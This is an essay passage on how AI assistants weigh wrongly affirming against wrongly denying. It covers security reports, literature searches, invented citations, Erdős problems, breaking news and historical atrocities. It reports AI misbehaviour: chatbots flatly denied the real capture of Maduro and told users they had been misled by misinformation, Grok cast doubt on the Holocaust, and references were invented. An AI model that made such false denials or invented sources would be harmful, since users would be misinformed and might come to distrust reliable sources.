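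Nine of the other 108 alerts, or 8%, are real flaws, so a failed reproduction does not show that a report is false. In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025), attempts to reproduce real vulnerabilities failed because an official description contained a mistake, the test system already had the fix, or the test checked the wrong place for the result. An assistant that rejected every report after a failed reproduction would dismiss valid ones.

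A working reproduction also doesn't show that a defect matters for security. Anthropic's scanner included reproductions with its November findings, but curl's team judged most of those findings to be ordinary bugs. To call a defect a vulnerability, somebody has to judge whether an attacker could gain anything from it, which depends on how people use the program and on the guarantees in its documentation.

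Tests can't show that code has no flaws, because they cover particular inputs, while "this code is safe" is a claim about all of them. Even if the original reproduction of a flaw no longer works after a fix, the flaw may remain and have another trigger. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes had not fully removed the vulnerability. They also found that reports of severe flaws that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code increased several-fold in 2026.

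### A private scan and a public report

If a missed vulnerability costs, say, 100 (D) and a further check costs 1 (c), the deny threshold is 1%. In a private scan, a false alarm takes up a little of the developer's time, so its cost (A) might be 2, and the assistant should call something a vulnerability if the probability is above 50%. A false report to a public project takes up the time of several maintainers. If that makes A 20, the affirm threshold is 95%.

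| Evidence about one function | Chance of a flaw | Private scan | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert, 99% specificity** | 31% | List as unchecked | Hold back |
| **Alert, 99.9% specificity** | 82% | Report as a flaw | Hold back |
| **Alert, 99% specificity, reproduced** | 97% | Report as a flaw | Send |
| **Alert, 99% specificity, not reproduced** | 8% | List as unchecked | Hold back |

A tool with 90% recall would need a specificity of about 99.98% on this project to reach 95% without a reproduction. Reproducing the flaw is much more practical. Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) notes that writing a reproduction was once a complicated part of a reporter's work but now takes "a prompt or two", which supports a low value for c.

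A reporter who cannot check a suspicion can only report it or stay silent, so there is a single threshold: reporting is better when the probability of a real vulnerability is above A/(A + D), or about 17%. Of the reports curl received in spring 2026, 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities, which is close to that threshold even without counting the ordinary bugs the reports revealed. A maintainer could therefore reasonably want such reports and still expect anyone with an AI tool to test a suspicion before sending it.

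Reporting findings as bugs instead of vulnerabilities can also help. Only 11% of the 45 findings in November were vulnerabilities, far below the 95% threshold, but 91% were real problems. If the harm from a false bug report is 10, half that of a false vulnerability report, the threshold for reporting a bug is 90%. The scanner could justifiably have reported the findings as bugs, with a note that some might affect security.

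Whether an assistant should say that code has no flaws depends on how much code the question covers. If the tool with 99% specificity raises no alert about a function, the chance of a flaw is about 0.05%, well below the deny threshold. But the tool raises no alert about 9,855 functions, and five of them are flawed. Even for a small program with a 30% chance of containing a single flaw, an assistant would need a recall of about 97.7% to justify saying it has none, and the highest recall among the general-purpose models that Dahiya and colleagues tested was 92.3%. When a developer asks whether a whole program is safe, the assistant should therefore describe its search instead, for example: "I found no vulnerabilities in these 40 files, but I did not run the program or check the packages it uses."

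## Literature search: missed studies and invented references

### Finding one paper and finding them all

A researcher who asks an AI assistant "Can you find me a paper on this?" needs only one relevant result, but one who asks "Has anyone done this?" needs a search that would have found the work if it existed. A tool can be good at the first task and bad at the second. Suppose ten papers cover a topic and a tool has an independent 30% chance of finding each one. It will find at least one paper 97% of the time but almost never find all ten. People also tend to ask the second question about work that few others have done, so there may be only one paper to find, and this tool would miss it 70% of the time.

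Systematic reviews need the most complete searches because they try to find and combine all the research on a question, and health authorities base guidelines on them. Reviewers search widely and discard most of the results. In one review of breast reconstruction, reviewers screened 6,308 records to find 41 relevant publications, or about 154 for each one they kept.

### AI search against finished reviews

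Researchers can measure a tool's recall against the list of studies in a finished review. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) tested Elicit Pro, an AI research assistant, against four reviews, including the one on breast reconstruction. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots with web search, using questions from 20 new reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews.

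| Search | Reference set | Recall | Share of results that belonged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original database searches** | 206 publications, 4 reviews | 94.5% | 7.6% |
| **Elicit Pro, early 2025** | The same 206 | 39.5% | 41.8% |
| **GPT-5.5, July 2026** | 442 studies, 20 reviews | 63.1% | 64.6% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5, July 2026** | The same 442 | 37.0% | 52.3% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026** | The same 442 | 17.3% | 69.0% |

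Gemini had the lowest recall and the highest share of relevant results, partly because it cited fewer than four studies per answer. It would be a good choice for someone who wants one relevant paper, but not for someone who wants all of them.

Elicit missed 125 of the 195 publications in the original reviews. It never retrieved 91 of them, although 76 of those were in the database it searches. It retrieved the other 34 but screened them out. One of these met every criterion but scored 4.8, and Elicit kept only publications that scored above 4.8. Elicit also found 11 eligible publications that the original reviewers had missed. The 94.5% figure for the original searches is probably too high, because nobody could count the publications that both searches missed.

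Asking the same chatbot again helped little. Twelve GPT-5.5 answers per review together found 69% of the studies, only slightly more than a typical single answer. All three chatbots together, with 36 answers per review, still missed 114 of the 442 studies.

These figures may understate what the chatbots can do. Liu and colleagues did not test the Deep Research modes, which search for longer before answering. They also told the chatbots not to use existing reviews, which are among the easiest places to find relevant studies.

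Another approach is to have the assistant write a query for a conventional database. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), AI-written queries for 81 reviews had an average recall of 62%, but 35 queries found every study and 18 found none. Better prompts raised the average to 87% and reduced the number that found none to three. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines on using AI in reviews, describes a search for "guidelines" or "guidance" that missed a relevant paper because its title used the word "recommendations" instead.

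AI screening can wrongly exclude relevant studies that the search found. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested an open model on research about diseases such as Ebola. When people screened the abstracts and the model screened the full texts, it kept 92% of the relevant articles. When the model did both, it kept 81%.

### How missing studies change a conclusion

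The chatbots were more likely to miss small trials. The median study they found had 195 participants, compared with 97 for those they missed, and each doubling in size raised a study's odds of being found by 50%. A review based on their searches could therefore be biased, whereas missing studies at random would mostly make it less precise.

Suppose a tool finds the large trials of a drug, which together have 750 patients in each group. Complications affect 12% of patients on the drug and 16% of those not taking it. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 7.5, so the drug appears to work. The tool misses several small trials, which together have 250 patients in each group and complication rates of 16% on the drug and 12.8% without it. Adding them shrinks the difference to 2.2 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 5.2, which includes no effect. A review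 based on the tool's results would therefore reach a different conclusion from one that included every trial, even though the tool found three-quarters of the patients.

Small trials are sometimes less reliable, and reviewers may have good reason to give them less weight, but reviewers can judge only the trials they have found.

### Invented references in published papers

Tools built for academic search rarely invent references. The librarian Aaron Tay checked 100 references from such tools and found that almost none were invented. He attributes this to the tools retrieving real papers and verifying each citation with ordinary code. Chatbots that search the web have also improved. In the Cochrane comparison, only 23 citations matched no real publication. All 23 came from Claude and made up about 0.8% of its citations.

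Invented references still reach published papers, and their number is rising. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from four large collections of papers. Some real references never match a database entry, so the researchers counted only the rise in unmatched titles since before ChatGPT. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that trends up to August continued. By August, an estimated 0.39% of references were invented on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar site used mainly by social scientists and lawyers.

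Other counts use papers instead of references:

- **Biomedicine:** An audit in *The Lancet* found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026, according to Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*.
- **Machine learning and security:** About one in twenty papers at the 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences had at least two references that were probably invented, as Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, report.
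- **Language technology:** Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three conferences over two years. Half were from the most recent, EMNLP 2025.

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different definitions. The *Lancet* audit also couldn't show that an AI had produced each fabrication, since fraudulent authors can invent references themselves.

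Reviewers catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions got past its moderators. They also traced biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the unmatched references remained. Some invented references now have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. A reader who looks one up may take the entry as confirmation that the work exists, as can happen with an invented court case that other web pages repeat.

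### Penalties and automatic checkers

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The announcement, which FlowingData (2026) reproduces, makes every author responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as invented references. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Gault (2026) reported that by October, submissions had doubled in two years and arXiv had begun to limit them.

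Conferences have also become stricter. ACL, a leading language technology conference, rejected more than 100 papers in 2026 that it had already accepted, after software flagged references that senior researchers confirmed did not exist. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, treats invented references as an ethics violation and rejects the papers without review. At EMNLP 2026, a single unverifiable reference can lead to rejection and bar all the paper's authors from that year's conference and the next, according to GPTZero, which supplies the conference's checking software. The NeurIPS board was less decisive after an analysis found at least 53 accepted papers with invented references. It said it was "actively monitoring developments", a response that *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) criticises.

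Such penalties make it important not to call a real reference fake. Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers on 104 references. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had problems, such as a wrong title or a source nobody could trace.

| Checker | Problem references missed (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| **RefChecker** | 1 | 36 |
| **CheckIfExist** | 2 | 34 |
| **Hallucinator** | 4 | 28 |
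| **HalRef** | 9 | 53 |
| **HalluCiteChecker** | 15 | 20 |

Even the checker with the fewest false alarms flagged 28% of the sound references. In a set of 10,000 references with arXiv's 0.39% rate of invented ones, it would flag about 2,800 real references and 21 invented ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

This test probably exaggerates the problem. It used only three documents, and some false alarms came from errors in extracting references from PDF files. When Russinovich and colleagues, who built RefChecker, scanned conference papers, they usually classed fewer than 1% of references as probably invented. Their full procedure, which includes a second check on the web, therefore cannot be rejecting half of the real references. It cost about four cents per paper in one scan.

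People still have to confirm what the software flags. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined papers on computing education and confirmed 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented. If wrongly rejecting a paper is 200 times as bad as spending a few more minutes on a reference, a conference should call the reference fake only when the chance that it is real is below 0.5%, and a software flag alone leaves that chance much higher.

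### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website that lists more than 1,000 of them as solved or open. He used "open" to mean only that he didn't know of a solution, as The Decoder explains.

In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the open Erdős problems, and it found a published solution. Scientific American reports that he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another 11. In October, Sellke announced the ten solutions, describing the problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5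 had found existing papers, and Weil deleted his post. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Sellke, Weil and Bloom.

The search had worked well, finding papers that Bloom had missed, but Weil described it wrongly. Bloom's "open" was an abstention, and Weil's post presented it as a denial that anyone had solved the problems. "Found solutions" is also ambiguous, because it can mean finding them in the literature or working them out.

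### More new results that were old

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof for Erdős problem 333. He believed it was the first one a language model had solved on its own before any human had. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published a solution in 1977. It was the second time this had happened to Barreto, who admitted the mistake and asked the site's members to "put greater focus on literature search", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

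Google DeepMind had already found the 1977 solution but had not yet published its results. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the project. The researchers ran an AI system on 700 problems listed as open and ended up with 13 correct answers to the questions Erdős had intended. For five, the system had found a published solution. For another four, it had produced its own solution, and people later found an earlier one. The other four seemed new, down from nine before the team and outside experts searched further.

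Checking whether a solution already existed took longer than any other step. One existing solution was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that it answered an Erdős question. Another problem was a variant of one from a 2012 Chinese competition. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source.

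Sometimes it's unclear whether an earlier solution exists. In January 2026, Barreto and a friend used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody could find a previous proof. The mathematician Carl Pomerance then showed that the methods in one of his earlier papers also solved it. According to Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, the AI's proof was still the first to address the problem explicitly. It can therefore be true both that nobody had published a solution and that the solution followed from published work, and an assistant should make clear which it is claiming.

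AI has also solved problems that really were open. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture from 1946 about distances between points. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 difficult problems that were still open in August, and GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. Claims that an AI has proved something new are now plausible, so readers can't dismiss them without checking the literature.

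Few people report failed searches. In a January 2026 post, Tao described a "strong reporting bias against disclosing negative results" when people try AI on open problems. He was writing about attempts to solve problems, but people who look for an old solution and find nothing have just as little reason to announce it. Feng and colleagues did report their uncertainty, calling their count of new results "at best, an upper bound" and saying it was plausible that somebody had found those results years earlier too.

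### Duplicated work and a polluted record

When a literature search misses a study, a researcher can spend months repeating the work, and the original author can be denied credit. People who look for an invented reference, including some librarians, usually lose a few minutes each. Maguire (2026), in *What is an AI hallucination?*, writes that a university library often sees students trying to find books and articles that don't exist.

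If 50 readers each spend five minutes looking for an invented paper, they lose about four hours in total. A missed paper that leads someone to repeat a six-month project might waste 1,000 hours, about 240 times as much. But most missed papers don't lead to a duplicated project, and an invented reference does more damage if other authors copy it.

These harms depend on what the user plans to do. In the table below, the burden of one more search (c) is 1, and D is the harm from wrongly saying that no such work exists. The last two columns apply the formula for empty searches to two base rates.

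| Purpose of the answer | D | Deny below | Recall needed, base rate 30% | Recall needed, base rate 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Casual reading** | 10 | 10% | 74% | 95% |
| **Systematic review** | 50 | 2% | 95% | 99.1% |
| **Claim of novelty** | 100 | 1% | 97.6% | 99.6% |

If a work has a 30% chance of existing before the search and GPT-5.5, with 63% recall, finds nothing, there is still about a 14% chance that it exists, which is too high even for casual reading. If the original database searches in Lau and Golder's comparison found nothing, the chance would be 2.3%, slightly too high for a systematic review. Finding nothing with both would lower it to 0.9% if their misses were independent, but both probably tend to miss obscure papers.

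The higher base rate fits claims about Erdős problems. Nine of DeepMind's 13 correct answers, or 69%, were to problems that had already been solved. The share may be lower for harder problems, since an easy one is more likely to have been solved in passing. For the easy ones, a search would need a recall above 99% to support a claim of novelty, and no search can be expected to find that large a share of offhand remarks.

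It is even harder to establish that a list of studies is complete. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, gives 95% recall as an example of a screening target, along with an explicit stopping rule. If 40 relevant studies exist and a review has a 95% chance of finding each one, it will find all 40 only about 13% of the time. Reviewers should therefore report their estimated recall instead of saying that there are no other studies.

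The affirm threshold also depends on how the references will be used. For a reading list, a false reference wastes one look-up, so an assistant can include doubtful papers if it labels them. In a manuscript, a false reference could lead to a year's ban. If that risk sets A at 100, each reference needs a 99% chance of being real. Claude's citations in the Cochrane comparison met that threshold, with about 0.8% untraceable. But a paper with 40 such references would have a 27% chance of including at least one invented reference, and one is enough for a penalty. Authors should look up every reference, which takes far less time than rewriting the paper.

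### A negative answer that others can check

Bloom's "open" label told readers that somebody had looked for a solution, but not where, when or with what words. A better negative answer gives those details, as in this invented example:

> "I found no randomised trial of melatonin for jet lag in children. On 5 December 2026 I searched PubMed, Semantic Scholar and ClinicalTrials.gov for 'melatonin' with 'jet lag' or 'circadian rhythm disorder', and with 'child' or 'adolescent'. I set no date limits and read all 84 abstracts. I did not search theses or papers without an English abstract, so a trial may still exist."

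A reader can repeat this search, add a word that the assistant overlooked, or try another database. A year later, someone else can search only for newer papers. Some AI tools make this difficult. Lau and Golder found Elicit's choice of the 500 most relevant papers less transparent and reproducible than a conventional database search. An assistant that uses such a tool should also run at least one ordinary database query that it can report in full.

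## News and history: real events denied and false ones affirmed

The published literature on a topic usually changes slowly, but the news can change within an hour, so a user who has just seen a headline may know about an event before the assistant does.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, the magazine Wired asked four assistants why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. Wired used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

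When a user asked about the capture of Maduro, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It said he was still in power and blamed the user's confusion on "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation", among other things. Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, also denied the capture and suggested that any claims the user had seen "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude doubted the event at first, then searched the web and corrected itself. Google's assistant also avoided the mistake, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

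Wired treated the capture as fact in its question. ChatGPT and Perplexity both replied as if this were a mistake and corrected it. The capture had happened, so their corrections were false denials.

### From missing knowledge to a denial

ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff was in September 2024, more than a year before the capture. Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models that have no information from after their cutoff. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disagreed in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was how ChatGPT determines when to search.

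Searching costs money and slows the answer down, so AI companies use automated systems to select which questions need it, and they don't disclose how those systems work. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore spent less computing power on it. The Tow Center argues that failing to search for a simple question about current events is a product defect if the company advertises live search.

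The Tow Center's test shows that a search could have supplied the answer. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT's decisions were inconsistent, because OpenAI may have changed something in between. Marcus suspected a patch when he found ChatGPT answering correctly within a couple of hours. If there was one, it may not have covered every conversation, since a blogger's account, Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, describes ChatGPT still refusing in April to accept Maduro's fall.

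ChatGPT could have abstained even without searching. A model can't remember events after its training cutoff, so its failure to remember one is no evidence of whether it happened.

To apply this reasoning, a model has to account for the possibility that an event happened after its cutoff, and Wired's question gave no date. Models can also be vague about what the present is. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested this with questions about the latest holders of titles. Models with only pretraining gave an answer that was current at their cutoff for 4% of the prompts and a real but older answer for 81%. After training on example conversations, models declined to answer 54% of the prompts. The stated cutoff is also only a rough guide, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past it.

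A model's existing beliefs may also count against a surprising event. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* sorts false facts by how strongly they conflict with what a model already believes, and assumes that claims about events after the model's cutoff don't conflict with its beliefs. That assumption doesn't always hold in politics, because a model that learned that Maduro was president will tend to expect that he still is.

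Anthropic had to state in Claude Opus 4.6's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, that Donald Trump was president and had taken office in January 2025. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) explains that the model would otherwise have denied this. Its training data included Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, which made a true claim about a later victory look like the same falsehood. Anthropic removed the line for Opus 4.7, which has a knowledge cutoff of January 2026.

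### Telling a correct user that they were deceived

ChatGPT and Perplexity also offered explanations of why the user might believe something false. The Tow Center warns that such answers may persuade people that someone has manipulated them. A user who accepts the explanation may trust a reliable newspaper less, which adds to the cost of a false denial (D). The explanation also makes the error harder to catch, because the user may dismiss further reports of the event as more misinformation.

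A user who did check could have found apparent support for the denial. AI-generated pictures of Maduro in custody spread within hours, and fact-checkers exposed them in articles such as EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*. Someone who read only that headline might conclude that the capture itself was invented, although the article says the White House had confirmed it. An assistant that searches the web could make the same mistake, so it should check separately whether the event happened and whether a picture shows it.

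### Authentic photographs called fake

People also ask assistants whether a picture is real. In 2025 the Tow Center gave seven AI models ten authentic news photographs (*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). Every model called at least one photograph AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six. Some models gave different verdicts on a downloaded photograph and a screenshot of it.

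GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza because its search had not found the image in reputable outlets. It reasoned that such a striking scene "would likely appear in press coverage". But a failed search is weak evidence that a photograph is fake, because GPT-5 correctly identified the place, date and photographer only about a quarter of the time. If half of the photographs users ask about are authentic, and a search finds a quarter of those, a photograph it doesn't find still has a 43% chance of being authentic.

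Dedicated image detectors make the same error. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five of them on 15 authentic photographs from the 2026 Iran war and on versions that it had altered with AI to change their meaning. These are the results from Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*:

| Detector | Authentic photos called fake (of 15) | Heavily altered photos called real (of 15) |
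|---|---|---|
| **ScamAI** | 6 | 3 |
| **ZeroGPT** | 3 | 1 |
| **AI or Not** | 1 | 0 |
| **Hive** | 0 | 4 or 6 |
| **Sightengine** | 0 | 10 |

The article gives two inconsistent figures for Hive. The two detectors that never called an authentic photograph fake missed more altered photographs than the others did, but AI or Not did well on both authentic and altered photographs.

A false denial that a video is real can lead people to affirm a false claim about events. During the war, rumours spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and he posted a video of himself in a café to refute them. Hive rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, probably because of a filter or light edit. Social media users then cited the rating as proof that he was dead.

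Assistants also accept fakes. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) found that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini failed to identify unwatermarked videos from OpenAI's Sora as AI-generated between 78% and 95% of the time. NPR (2025) reported that in June 2025 Grok gave contradictory verdicts on one fake video of a bombed airport, sometimes within minutes. When NPR asked Claude about pictures that supposedly showed the same conflict, Claude replied that it couldn't authenticate them either way.

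### Audits of false claims and withheld answers

Developers could try to prevent errors like the one about Maduro by making an assistant accept any event that a user mentions, but it would then spread hoaxes. One AI search summary announced a death that had not happened, according to the Tom's Guide headline *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims even after it had published articles about them.

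NewsGuard regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news and records whether each chatbot repeats the claim, debunks it or withholds an answer. The table combines NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) with its audits for June (NewsGuard (2025)) and July (NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025)). The debunked shares for the two Augusts are 100% minus the other two shares.

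| | Repeated the claim | Withheld an answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August 2024** | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| **June 2025** | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| **July 2025** | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| **August 2025** | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between the two Augusts, chatbots gained live web search and stopped withholding answers. False and correct answers both became more common. Assuming a correct answer does no harm, this change was an improvement only if repeating a false claim is less than about 1.8 times as bad as withholding an answer.

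The increase in false answers may be smaller than "nearly doubles" suggests. The rate was only 20% in July 2025, and NewsGuard used different claims in different months, so some of the jump in August probably came from harder claims. In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

A more recent test had somewhat better results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them. Researchers asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the assumption when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact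 shelled.

NPR counted some partly useful answers as failures. In one, Meta AI repeated a false claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Many users would stop reading before that caveat.

These audits tested only false claims, so they can't measure false denials. ChatGPT's reply about Maduro would have counted as a debunk if the capture had been a hoax. A fair audit would mix false claims with equally surprising true ones.

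Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 test in which researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC stories published the same day. The researchers changed a detail in some of the questions to make the premise false. Four leading models answered 88% to 96% of the unaltered questions correctly, but only 19% (GPT-5) to 70% (Grok 4) of the altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of those questions correctly, so noticing a false premise did not ensure a correct answer.

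Most errors came from the search. In 39% of the wrong answers the chatbot had not found relevant material, and in another 33% it had relied on a different story about the same subject. When it found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer. Average accuracy was 79% for stories from the BBC's Hindi service and at least 89% for the other five services, so finding nothing in a search is weaker evidence that an event didn't happen if the event was covered mainly by Hindi-language outlets. But the questions were about details in real stories, so the study doesn't show how often the chatbots would deny that an event had happened.

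### Anthropic's instructions for later events

Anthropic now tells Claude to abstain on some recent claims. *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the Korean page for a system prompt dated 1 September, puts the model's reliable cutoff at the end of June 2026. It says that Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that it can't verify without a search, and should point the user to web search. A Claude model that followed this rule without web access would have told Wired that it couldn't verify whether US forces had captured Maduro.

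The rule helps only if the model recognises that an event may be recent, which is difficult when the user gives no date. Taken literally, it also forbids some safe denials, such as denying that a president who died decades ago returned to office last week. The page contains Anthropic's instructions but doesn't show how often Claude follows them.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Both dates fall after Claude Opus 5's cutoff, so Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 includes a notice describing the suspension, with an instruction to confirm it if asked. Willison (2026) quoted the notice on 9 August and explained that it stops Claude from giving wrong answers about the episode. The archive in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that the notice was already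 in the version dated 24 July.

Without the notice, Claude might have denied something embarrassing about its own developer, and users could have taken the denial for a cover-up. A notice lets the model confirm an event instead of abstaining, but somebody has to write one for each event. The general rule needs no updating and covers events nobody at Anthropic has anticipated.

### Atrocities in settled history

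Assistants can also be wrong about events that historians have documented for decades. UNESCO's 2024 report *AI and the Holocaust* gives examples of both false affirmations and false denials. ChatGPT invented a "Holocaust by drowning", in which the Nazis supposedly drowned Jews en masse in rivers and lakes, and Google's Bard made up quotations from witnesses. An app that imitated historical figures falsely denied that Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, had been intentionally involved in the Holocaust.

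Invented Holocaust testimony is harmful, as denial is, even though it doesn't dispute that the crime happened. Deniers can use one exposed invention to cast doubt on genuine witnesses. A quotation from a survivor, however fluent, therefore needs a traceable source, just as a court case does.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, said that without primary evidence it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. Historians have a great deal of this evidence, including Nazi records and population data. Grok presented its answer as cautious, but unwarranted doubt about the death toll is a common form of Holocaust denial. In November 2025 it made an outright false denial, writing in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection.

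Such answers can have different causes:

- **Error:** The model has learned something wrong or has invented it. The answers often vary with the wording of the question, and better sources usually help.
- **Censorship:** The developer blocks a subject, often because a government requires it. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, for example, has refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The refusal is an abstention, but a lack of evidence is not the reason for it.
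- **Deliberate instruction:** Someone tells the model to take a position. An abrupt change in its answers suggests a new instruction, because retraining a model takes longer.

The cause is hard to identify from outside. Grok's explanation for its May answer was a programming error and an unauthorised change, but a chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. xAI did confirm an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that week, when explaining unprompted posts about "white genocide" in South Africa. The change may also have caused the answer about the Holocaust, but xAI's statement did not establish that.

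Censorship can also influence a model whose developer blocks nothing. NPR cites a *Nature* study in which models described China's government and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of the Chinese-language media that models learn from. A user can sometimes expose such a bias by asking the same question in another language.

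Better estimates of probability would correct some errors but would not end censorship. A developer that faces punishment for discussing a massacre may block the subject however high a probability the model assigns to the event. The threshold for answering then depends on the harm to the developer instead of the harm to the user.

### Thresholds for breaking news and for history

Suppose the penalty is 20 for wrongly denying a news event (D), 20 for wrongly confirming one (A), and 1 for abstaining (c). The assistant should then say no if the probability that the event happened is below 5% and yes if it is above 95%. The table shows how a search could affect its answer if half of the events users ask about are real. All the figures are made up.

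| Search result | How often real events produce it | How often hoaxes produce it | Chance that the event is real | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing, in the first minutes** | 90% | 100% | 47% | No verdict |
| **Only social media posts, in the first hour** | 80% | 30% | 73% | No verdict |
| **Reports from two independent news agencies** | 70% | 1% | 99% | Yes |
| **Nothing, a day later** | 1% | 100% | 1% | No |

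Finding no reports of an event just after it supposedly happened is little evidence that it didn't happen. A day later, the lack of reports is strong evidence against an event as prominent as the capture of a president, but much weaker evidence against a local event that few outlets would cover. Because the best reply can change within hours, an assistant should state when it searched.

The deny threshold should be lower for safety warnings. If someone asks whether a missile has hit a nearby chemical plant, a false denial might carry a penalty of 1,000, so the assistant should say "no" only if the probability of a strike is below 0.1%. Under these assumptions, even an empty search a day later would not justify a "no". The assistant should instead abstain and tell the user to follow official alerts while waiting for confirmation.

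The exact thresholds hardly matter for the central facts of well-documented history. The probability that the Holocaust happened is as close to 100% as that of any historical event, so an assistant should say plainly that it happened, with or without a search. "I can neither confirm nor deny it" is a good reply about this morning's news, but giving that reply about the Holocaust would suggest a doubt that the evidence doesn't support.

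The thresholds still matter for details such as a survivor's quotation or a massacre in a particular village. If either error is 100 times as bad as having to check an archive, the assistant should deny the detail when its probability is below 1% and affirm it when its probability is above 99%. Many details will fall in between, especially in places where the killers destroyed the records. An assistant can say that it couldn't trace a quotation while stating clearly that the massacre described in the quotation took place.

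## Whether models can follow thresholds set by cost

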